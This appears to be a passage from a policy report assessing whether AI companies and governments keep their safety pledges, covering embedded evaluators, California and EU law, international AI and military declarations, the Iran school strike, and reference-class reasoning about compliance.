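On 11 July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone could download, saying the company needed time for more safety tests and could not take the weights back afterwards. OpenAI released two such models 25 days later, on 5 August. Outsiders could not tell how much of the delay was due to safety, and the company was still selling access to its stronger models in the meantime. In 2019 OpenAI had taken nine months to release the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would misuse, but the stakes were lower because it had no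 significant product to sell at the time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders could judge such decisions better if they could see the evidence behind them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators the access of an employee. Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

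Anthropic started with METR, the nonprofit that tracks safety frameworks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to what its own risk teams have. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The published terms of three of these arrangements differ in how much each evaluator can see and publish.

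| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six staff, with access like that of the company's own risk teams | Anthropic cannot veto findings, but can require redactions in set categories and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; what employees say needs its confirmation or independent proof |
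| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them for internal use only | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the group can publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar rights. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves which staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, including those on internal-only models that the public will not see.

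Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, therefore argued that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's pledge, although it had plausibly met the looser terms of the White House Accord. He still welcomed the arrangement because OpenAI had accepted it voluntarily. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. It is too early to say whether OpenAI is late in keeping Altman's promise or has quietly replaced it with an easier one.

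Because METR had such access to Anthropic, the public did not have to rely only on the company's judgement of whether its models had crossed its early warning threshold. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the text. In November, METR reviewed the August edition in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

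The limits became visible the same day. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate for both safety and business reasons, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But readers have to trust METR on the evidence, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

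Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet settled what evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which could make it reluctant to alarm them. All these arrangements depend on the AI companies' consent, so a company that dislikes the findings can decline to invite the evaluators back.

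### Pledges that became law

A law can remove a company's choice about whether to keep a pledge. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act turned several of the companies' voluntary promises into legal obligations. The main requirements of the California law apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The EU's safety rules cover general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

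| Earlier promise | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Must publish one and follow it | Must assess and reduce systemic risks; companies that sign the code of practice write a framework and give it to the regulator |
| Report on new models | Must publish a report by the time of release | Must give technical documentation to the regulator on request |
| Share information about dangers | Must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Must report serious incidents without undue delay |
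| Test models for severe risks | Must describe the assessments and their results | Must test models, including by simulated attack |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with revenue of $50 billion could face an EU fine of $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. A $1 million fine would not deter a developer that stood to lose $100 million by delaying a release, though the developer might lose customers if it were publicly found to have broken the law.

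California's law also lets companies rewrite their frameworks without the state's approval, though a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic now addresses legal requirements in a separate compliance framework, so it would not necessarily break the law by departing from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The EU's rules are harder to avoid because the rules themselves, rather than a company's own document, impose the duty to reduce systemic risks. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

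The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show this in another way. Mistral had missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework, but accepted a similar commitment once it was backed by law.

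Neither law has had much time to be enforced. California's took effect in January 2026, and the EU's timetable gave the Commission power to fine developers of general-purpose models from August. In an early dispute in California, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

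Anthropic says its original policy helped to inform these laws, and it counts them among the policy's successes. If so, the pledge had an effect that a check on the company's own compliance would miss. The 1985 ozone convention likewise required little and preceded a much stricter agreement. But legislators mainly adopted the promises to write, test and report, and California left out the most demanding one, which was to withhold a model whose risks are too high.

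### Amodei's case for legislation

Amodei wants the law to go further but opposes a general pause. In September 2026 *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to slow the improvement of their models so that work on safety could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded favourably. Two months later *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. Leading developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block dangerous training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

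The plan addresses the reason Anthropic gave for weakening its policy, because the law would make Anthropic's American rivals wait too. The law would bind foreign rivals only if it covered developers abroad or other governments passed similar laws.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company shaping the rules to suit itself. A rich company can afford costly tests more easily than a new competitor can, and a compulsory wait could protect whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticised the September essay on different grounds. He agreed that a commercial race was dangerous and that regulation could change it, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was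 winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Amodei's motives are hard to infer, because a sincere developer and a self-interested one could both ask for rules that bind their rivals. The details of a law would be better evidence. A required wait before using a much stronger model would first hold back the company that had one, which is a real disadvantage for a leader like Anthropic. If the same wait applied to companies trying to catch up, it could also keep the leader ahead. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, as California's revenue threshold does. The charge of regulatory capture would be stronger if Congress dropped such exemptions or let the leading companies write the tests. It would be weaker if an independent regulator could stop Anthropic's own training.

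## What governments did after endorsing AI declarations

Governments' promises about AI are harder to check than companies' promises. It is easy to tell whether a developer has published a safety framework, but a government can present almost any AI policy as keeping a broad promise.

### The main texts

| Text | Main requests | Endorsed by | United States | China | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
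| OECD AI Principles, 2019, revised 2024 | Trustworthy AI that people can override or shut down | 47 governments by 2024, counting the EU | Yes | No | Database of national policies, periodic reviews |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, 2021 | Ethical assessments; no social scoring or mass surveillance | 193 member states | Not a member at the time | Yes | Governments' own reports |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Study severe risks together; build public capacity to test models | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Later summits, a scientific report |
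| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Support safety institutes and cooperation among them | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | A network of institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | The next summit |
| General Assembly resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Safe AI for development; stop using systems that cannot respect human rights | All members, without a vote | Yes, as lead sponsor | Yes | No country-by-country checks |
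| General Assembly resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Help poorer countries build AI capacity | All members, without a vote | Yes | Yes, as lead sponsor | No country-by-country checks |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 signatories | No | Yes | No country-by-country checks |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Wider access to AI; voluntary cooperation | About 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Voluntary initiatives |

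China never joined the OECD text, but in June 2019 it accepted similar principles in the G20.

Sources differ on how many signatories the New Delhi text has. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 countries and international organisations, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91 countries and organisations. Late signatures probably explain most of the difference. Russia signed, according to ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

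The New Delhi text attracted more support than the Bletchley Declaration but committed governments to less. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the text contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists its seven themes, which include economic growth, science and skills as well as secure and trusted systems. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a decisive shift at the summit from discussing hazards to spreading AI's benefits. A government could hardly break such a text, so signing it shows little about whether it keeps difficult promises.

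The OECD does the most to follow up, with an online database of more than a thousand national AI policies. But a listed policy may achieve nothing, and the government may have planned it anyway. President Trump launched a national AI initiative in February 2019, three months before the OECD adopted its principles. The compliance scores for the G7 and G20 have the same weakness, since they mostly reward activity.

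In 2021 the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, including China, agreed to an unusually specific restraint in their recommendation on AI, that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Nine months later the UN human rights office reported that China had built a large and systematic surveillance operation in Xinjiang, a region with many Muslim Uyghurs. China called the report disinformation and said it was fighting terrorism within the law. The report does not establish a breach of the recommendation, because much of the evidence predated the recommendation, which does not define "mass surveillance". The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

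American policy at the General Assembly also changed. In March 2024 the Biden administration led a resolution that called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, though it let each state decide which systems those were. The Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against the appointments, arguing that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. UN bodies have continued to produce texts on AI regardless. In October 2026 the Human Rights Council passed a resolution warning of the threats AI systems pose. Swissinfo's *UN Human Rights Council in Geneva calls for safeguards on AI* (2026) describes it as the Council's first resolution on the issue.

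### Building the capacity to test models

Two commitments are specific enough to track. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments resolved to cooperate on "developing relevant public sector capability", which in practice meant hiring people who could test advanced models for the state. The Seoul Declaration added support for creating or expanding AI safety institutes.

Britain had begun its work on AI safety before either text was adopted. In 2023 it set up a £100 million taskforce, which it turned into the AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test leading models.

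The United States announced its own AI safety institute on the first day of the Bletchley summit. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. President Trump then rescinded President Biden's executive order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. In June 2025 his commerce secretary renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new administration kept the staff and the model testing but gave them a different purpose. That autumn the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it judged less capable and less secure than American ones.

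At least nine of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration had set up or designated a testing body by early 2026. They were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China linked several existing research organisations into a network that serves as its counterpart to the testing bodies abroad. Many of the other signatories develop no leading models and may see little use for their own institute.

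The declarations did little to bring about the first two institutes, because both governments were planning them before the Bletchley summit. They more plausibly influenced the countries that followed. Ten members, counting the EU, formed an international network in 2024, and some of them have tested models jointly. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name.

Setting up an institute was also a fairly easy promise for a rich government to keep. An institute costs little compared with a defence budget, and it gives ministers information they want about a powerful technology. Most institutes cannot compel a developer to cooperate, so Google was able to wait until it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before giving the model to the British institute. The European Commission's AI Office is an exception because it has legal powers under the AI Act.

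The Bletchley summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, with experts nominated by about 30 countries. The first full edition came out in January 2025. According to the report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the United States did not back the second edition, which came out in February 2026.

### Agreeing when a risk is severe

The second undertaking was made in Seoul in May 2024, when ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, meaning levels of capability that would be too dangerous without adequate safeguards. The British government announced that the participants would develop proposals before the Paris summit of February 2025.

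As groundwork, the OECD consulted the public on thresholds in the summer of 2024, and that November the network of institutes published a joint statement on how to assess risks. But the governments that had asked companies to define their thresholds by the Paris summit did not agree on any themselves. The summit's statement contained no thresholds and little about severe risks of any kind.

The change of government in Washington explains only part of this. President Trump took office eight months after the Seoul summit and three weeks before the one in Paris, but France had also widened the agenda to include jobs, culture and investment. The Paris text also went to a different and larger group of countries, some of which had never agreed to work on thresholds.

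Both theories of compliance can explain why governments built institutes but did not agree on thresholds. The enforcement explanation is that an agreed threshold would put pressure on a government to stop a model made by one of its own companies, while an institute commits it to nothing. The managerial explanation is that governments know how to fund a laboratory, but nobody yet knows how to measure severe risk reliably. The managerial explanation will look weaker if governments still avoid thresholds once the measurements improve.

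### Military AI declarations

A state is likely to sacrifice more by holding back on military AI, because it may lose an advantage in war. Governments have endorsed a series of non-binding texts in this area too, but support from the two leading AI powers has declined.

| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
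| Political Declaration, led by the US, November 2023 | More than 50 by 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 on a later list | No | No |

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the most detailed of the first three, but it has no inspection procedure. Under it, states should conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems thoroughly and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. They should also train personnel to make "context-informed judgments" and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

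The American government weakened one part of the text to broaden support. The version it published in February 2023 called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the one it opened for endorsement that November did not mention nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the same principle a year later, so the omission did not mean that the United States opposed it.

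The other three texts came from a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed up to 20 principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. States would also share information on how they oversee such systems, but only "where consistent with national security", so a government could withhold almost anything without departing from the text.

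More states signed later. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, counted 40 endorsers in late February. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) page lists 45, including Britain, France, Turkey, Ukraine, Pakistan and South Korea. All six have substantial armed forces, and Ukraine signed while fighting a war in which it depends heavily on drones, so military need alone does not make a government refuse to sign. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on the list.

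The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes the United States and China as increasingly detached from these talks. Their absence from the declaration need not mean they objected to its principles. Waldersee (2026) reported from A Coruña in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. China told the summit that it would keep cooperating with other countries, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. RSIS doubts there will be a fourth summit.

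### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent longer negotiating in Geneva over weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, and those talks could still produce a binding text. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members have added binding protocols before, including a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995.

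In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told their expert group on autonomous weapons to draft the elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the resulting draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross had joined the UN Secretary-General in calling for a binding treaty by 2026. They repeated the call in August and said the risks had intensified, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

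Supporters' proposals became less ambitious as the November conference approached. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that Peru's ambassador then suggested 15 days a year for two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A protocol would bind the states that joined it.

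The conference did not agree to that either. On 21 November its members gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to draw up an "international instrument" and put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons and that the talks must take account of states' defence interests.

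They were in a small minority. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots of 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against. Governments that don't expect to build such weapons give up little by supporting a treaty, so the count is a better measure of how many governments support one than of their willingness to make sacrifices.

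The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted that members had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately, and Stop Killer Robots thought the mandate too weak. The decision moved the talks from collecting elements to drafting a text, but the members' position on legal force was the same in November 2026 as in 2023.

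The supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments that favoured bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions did when they concluded treaties outside this forum in 1997 and 2008. Many members of those treaties gave up weapons they had owned, but the largest military powers, the United States, Russia and China, did not join and remained free to use theirs.

### AI-assisted targeting in the war on Iran

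The 2026 war on Iran shows how hard it would be to establish that a state had broken a promise to keep human judgment over the use of force. The phrase comes from Pentagon policy, which in a 2023 directive required commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The non-binding declarations use similar language.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose and manage targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

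A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Each target could still have had a longer review, because many people work at the same time and planners prepare target lists before a war starts. If 50 teams had split the first day's targets equally, each team would have had 72 minutes per target. The military has not published how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took, so the pace of the strikes is a reason for concern but doesn't prove that nobody exercised judgment.

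One strike on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor says it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, while other reports put the number of children at 123. American officials have told several news organisations that the United States was involved. They blamed outdated intelligence, a failure to heed warnings and too much reliance on AI.

International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) attributes similar findings to an unreleased Pentagon review, including one about cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. It also reports that American personnel knew within hours that they had hit a school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, traces these findings to a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts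 from officials involved in the review. The headlines about the Pentagon blaming AI therefore rest on what officials told reporters, and the Pentagon has published no such conclusion.

The military began an investigation in March. Members of Congress asked for the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported that the military had delayed a separate review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

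Critics disagree about what went wrong. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that "meaningful human control" is harder to ensure when operators have so little time to check each target. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, cared less about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards. He said false assumptions often caused civilian deaths before AI, and software copying the same process could produce the same errors faster. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that AI can speed up targeting but argues that analysts must know when to question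 a machine's recommendation.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Human approval does not show that a target was properly assessed, because an officer can approve it without the time or information to assess it. Amodei's uncertainty about Claude's role also suggests that a developer may be unable to check how a military customer uses its model.

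Anthropic had tried to limit military uses by contract. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon moved to cut ties with the company. The limit on autonomous weapons does not cover a system that recommends targets for people to approve.

To establish a breach of the human judgment principle, an investigator would have to answer a series of questions.

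| Question | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Did the principle cover Maven? | The Pentagon directive concerns weapons with autonomous functions, while Maven supports decisions by people. The Political Declaration covers military AI more broadly. |
| Did AI contribute to choosing the school? | Officials speaking to reporters blame over-reliance on AI. Palantir denies that there is evidence against its software. |
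| How did people check the target? | The Pentagon has not published the time they took or the information they saw. |
| Was the check good enough? | No declaration defines "appropriate" judgment or care. |
| Would a better check have prevented the strike? | Perhaps, if officers had acted on the reported warnings. But outdated intelligence could also have misled a careful reviewer. |

None of this settles whether the strike broke the laws of war, which bind the United States whatever it has signed on AI. Those laws require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The strike might also have happened without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error.

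Publishing the Pentagon's findings could answer most of the factual questions. Until then, the United States controls the evidence about its own conduct, much as AI companies control the evidence outsiders need to judge their safety pledges. But a company can give evaluators access without revealing how a country fights its wars.

### Whether refusing to sign means that states take the texts seriously

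Some governments refuse to sign non-binding declarations they dislike, even though they could sign and then ignore them. This suggests that they expect a signature to have consequences. For example, critics could quote the text back at them, or later negotiators could treat it as the starting point for a treaty.

The American record gives this idea some support. The United States declined to sign the Paris and A Coruña texts but signed the New Delhi Declaration, which contained no concrete commitments. The A Coruña text set out new principles on military AI, and the United States declined it three weeks before using AI-assisted targeting on a large scale in Iran. There is no public evidence that the coming war influenced that decision.

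The American and British refusals to sign the Paris statement are harder to interpret. The statement committed its signatories to little, and The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* reports that 61 signed, including China and India. Vice President Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States therefore seems to have refused partly because it disliked the direction of the text, and Britain because it found the text too weak. Britain later signed at A Coruña and New Delhi.

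A government's refusal to endorse a declaration can also depend more on who proposed it than on its content. The government may want to show displeasure with the hosts, satisfy voters at home or avoid supporting a rival's project. China has declined every military AI text since 2023 while endorsing most of the broad civilian ones, and the United States opposed a UN scientific panel whose work would not have bound it.

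The Geneva talks are better evidence because the dispute is about legal force itself. The United States was willing to discuss norms for autonomous weapons but resisted a commitment to make them binding. If it thought it could ignore a treaty as easily as a declaration, it would have had less reason to resist. American officials may expect a treaty to influence military lawyers, allies and courts even without penalties, or they may simply want to avoid a precedent. Either way, they act as though binding and non-binding promises differ, which supports the pessimists' assumption that AI declarations are weaker because they lack legal force.

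## How much the Security Council record adds to a forecast about AI

Even if legal force matters, the pessimistic argument also depends on the Security Council's record being a good guide to whether AI pledges will be honoured. *Global AI resolution is a step forward*, a consumer-technology column in Android Central, makes the popular version of this comparison. It contrasts a UN resolution on AI with Security Council resolutions, which carry legal weight, and adds that the UN is only as powerful as a few major countries allow. It also says those countries can veto any resolution, but they have no veto in the General Assembly.

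### Where the two records differ

Council resolutions often address governments that opposed them, while the parties to an AI declaration chose to sign it. That is a reason to expect better compliance with AI pledges than with Council demands, at least at first. But signatories can change their minds. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on institutional vetoes as a tool of AI governance, notes that states can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with limited consequences, as North Korea did in 2003, and concludes that voluntary frameworks are inherently fragile.

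One party's exit can also weaken the others' commitment. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international security arrangements for lessons about AI. It describes how Iran kept to the 2015 nuclear agreement for a time after the United States withdrew in 2018, then reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. An AI developer can leave a promise more easily than a state can, by revising its own safety framework, whereas the addressee of a Council resolution cannot rewrite it alone. Consent therefore makes outright breaches less likely but makes the promise easier to abandon.

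Another difference is that the Council often wants a government to reverse course, for instance by withdrawing from territory or giving up weapons, while most AI declarations call for reports, tests and cooperation. This is a strong reason to expect better compliance with AI pledges in general, but almost no reason to expect it for the few burdensome ones. Even those may be somewhat easier to comply with than a demand for withdrawal. A developer that delays a model forgoes income it does not yet have, whereas a government that withdraws gives up land its supporters may already regard as theirs. But the developer may permanently lose customers to a rival, even if the delay is short.

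Companies, unlike states, answer to courts, customers, staff and investors. A court can penalise a company for misleading customers or shareholders about its safety practices, and California can fine a developer for departing from its published framework. But these groups do not always want restraint. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) argues that users have an interest in restraining AI companies but no leverage over them, and that the companies, which do have leverage, have no interest in limiting their own profits. He accepts that privacy campaigns shifted markets at least modestly, and suggests that organised users might do the same for AI.

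In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board, which did not answer to investors, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. Chesterman quotes several commentators' verdict that "the money always wins". The episode shows that employees and investors can defeat a body set up to put other goals ahead of profit, though it does not show that staff would oppose keeping a specific safety pledge, because the dispute was not about one. Accountability of this kind probably helps with promises that a court can check against a document, such as publishing a report. It is a much weaker reason to expect a company to hold back a profitable model.

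Breaches of an AI declaration would be harder to see than breaches of many UN resolutions, which is a reason to expect less compliance. Outsiders can photograph a settlement or an army that has not withdrawn, but they cannot see a skipped test inside a laboratory. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991 with more than 50,000 employees, although it had joined the treaty banning such weapons. The treaty had no inspections, and Western governments learned the programme's scope only when one senior scientist defected in 1989 and another in 1992. Similarly, an opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002.

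A developer that quietly dropped a safety test would need to keep far fewer people silent than the Soviet Union did. Employees of a private company can leak more safely than Soviet scientists could, but they may not know what the company promised or whether a colleague kept the promise. As with cyberattacks, undiscovered breaches could make the true record much worse than the known one.

### The reference-class problem

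A forecaster can estimate how likely a developer is to keep a promise by looking at how similar promises turned out, but must first decide which promises are similar. Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that one event can fall into several classes, and that its probability can change with the class chosen. He argues that all the main interpretations of probability face versions of this problem, although philosophers have usually treated it as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency.

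Consider a developer's pledge to withhold a model that exceeds a danger threshold. It belongs to at least five classes.

| Reference class | What the pledge shares with it | Record | Forecast it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council demands on powerful or protected states | A powerful addressee and a high cost | Mostly resisted in the cases examined earlier | Broken |
| G7 summit promises | A public, voluntary commitment | About two thirds fully kept in the latest assessment | Kept |
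| Chemical companies' safety code | A promise by competing companies | Fewer accidents, but no faster cuts in pollution | Kept if the company itself benefits |
| The halt to nuclear tests | Restraint between rivals | No announced test by the five permanent members since 1996 | Kept while rivals keep it |
| Costly pledges by AI developers | The same companies and technology | Two leading developers loosened theirs | Rewritten |

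None of these classes is the single right one, because a broad class supplies more cases but many differ from the pledge in important ways, while a narrow class fits better but may contain only a handful. Forecasters usually choose between two classes by making many forecasts with each and seeing which does better. Developers have made too few demanding pledges, over too few years, for anyone to do that yet.

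In *Artificial intelligence is rare bright spot for global governance*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer (2024) treated AI as an exception to the recent disappointments of international cooperation, which included the Council's failure to stop Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He wrote in November 2024, before the United States declined to sign the Paris statement and voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, so AI looks less exceptional now. Governments still created that panel while the Council was deadlocked over Ukraine. Deadlock on one subject therefore does not rule out agreement on another, although agreement does not show that governments will honour what they agreed to.

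### Why weaker texts need not fail more often

If binding texts contain harder promises than non-binding ones, their failures do not support the popular argument that non-binding texts must fail more. In the invented example below, legal force makes parties more likely to keep promises at every level of difficulty, yet they keep a larger share of the non-binding promises overall.

| | Costly promises kept | Easy promises kept | All promises kept |
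|---|---|---|---|
| 100 binding promises | 24 of 80 (30%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 42% |
| 100 non-binding promises | 4 of 20 (20%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 68% |

Legal force adds ten percentage points to compliance in both middle columns. The totals show lower compliance for binding promises because most of them are hard to keep, while most of the non-binding ones are easy. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that legal force makes parties less likely to keep their word.

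The example is consistent with the pessimists' conclusion about burdensome promises, because in it, non-binding promises of that kind are kept less often than binding ones. But to support that conclusion, pessimists need to know how often powerful states meet burdensome binding demands and how much legal force increases their compliance. Existing counts of Council compliance provide neither figure. The difference in consent also remains, because many addressees of the burdensome binding demands never agreed to them.

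Even among treaties, legal form is a poor guide to how hard a commitment is to keep. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, a binding climate treaty that measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels. Russia's emissions had already fallen greatly after the Soviet economy collapsed, so meeting its target required little effort. Chesterman's *Untied Nations?* (2025) recounts a similar example from the legal scholar Eric Posner, who imagined a society whose law only requires people to eat at least once a day and to wear clothes when it is cold.

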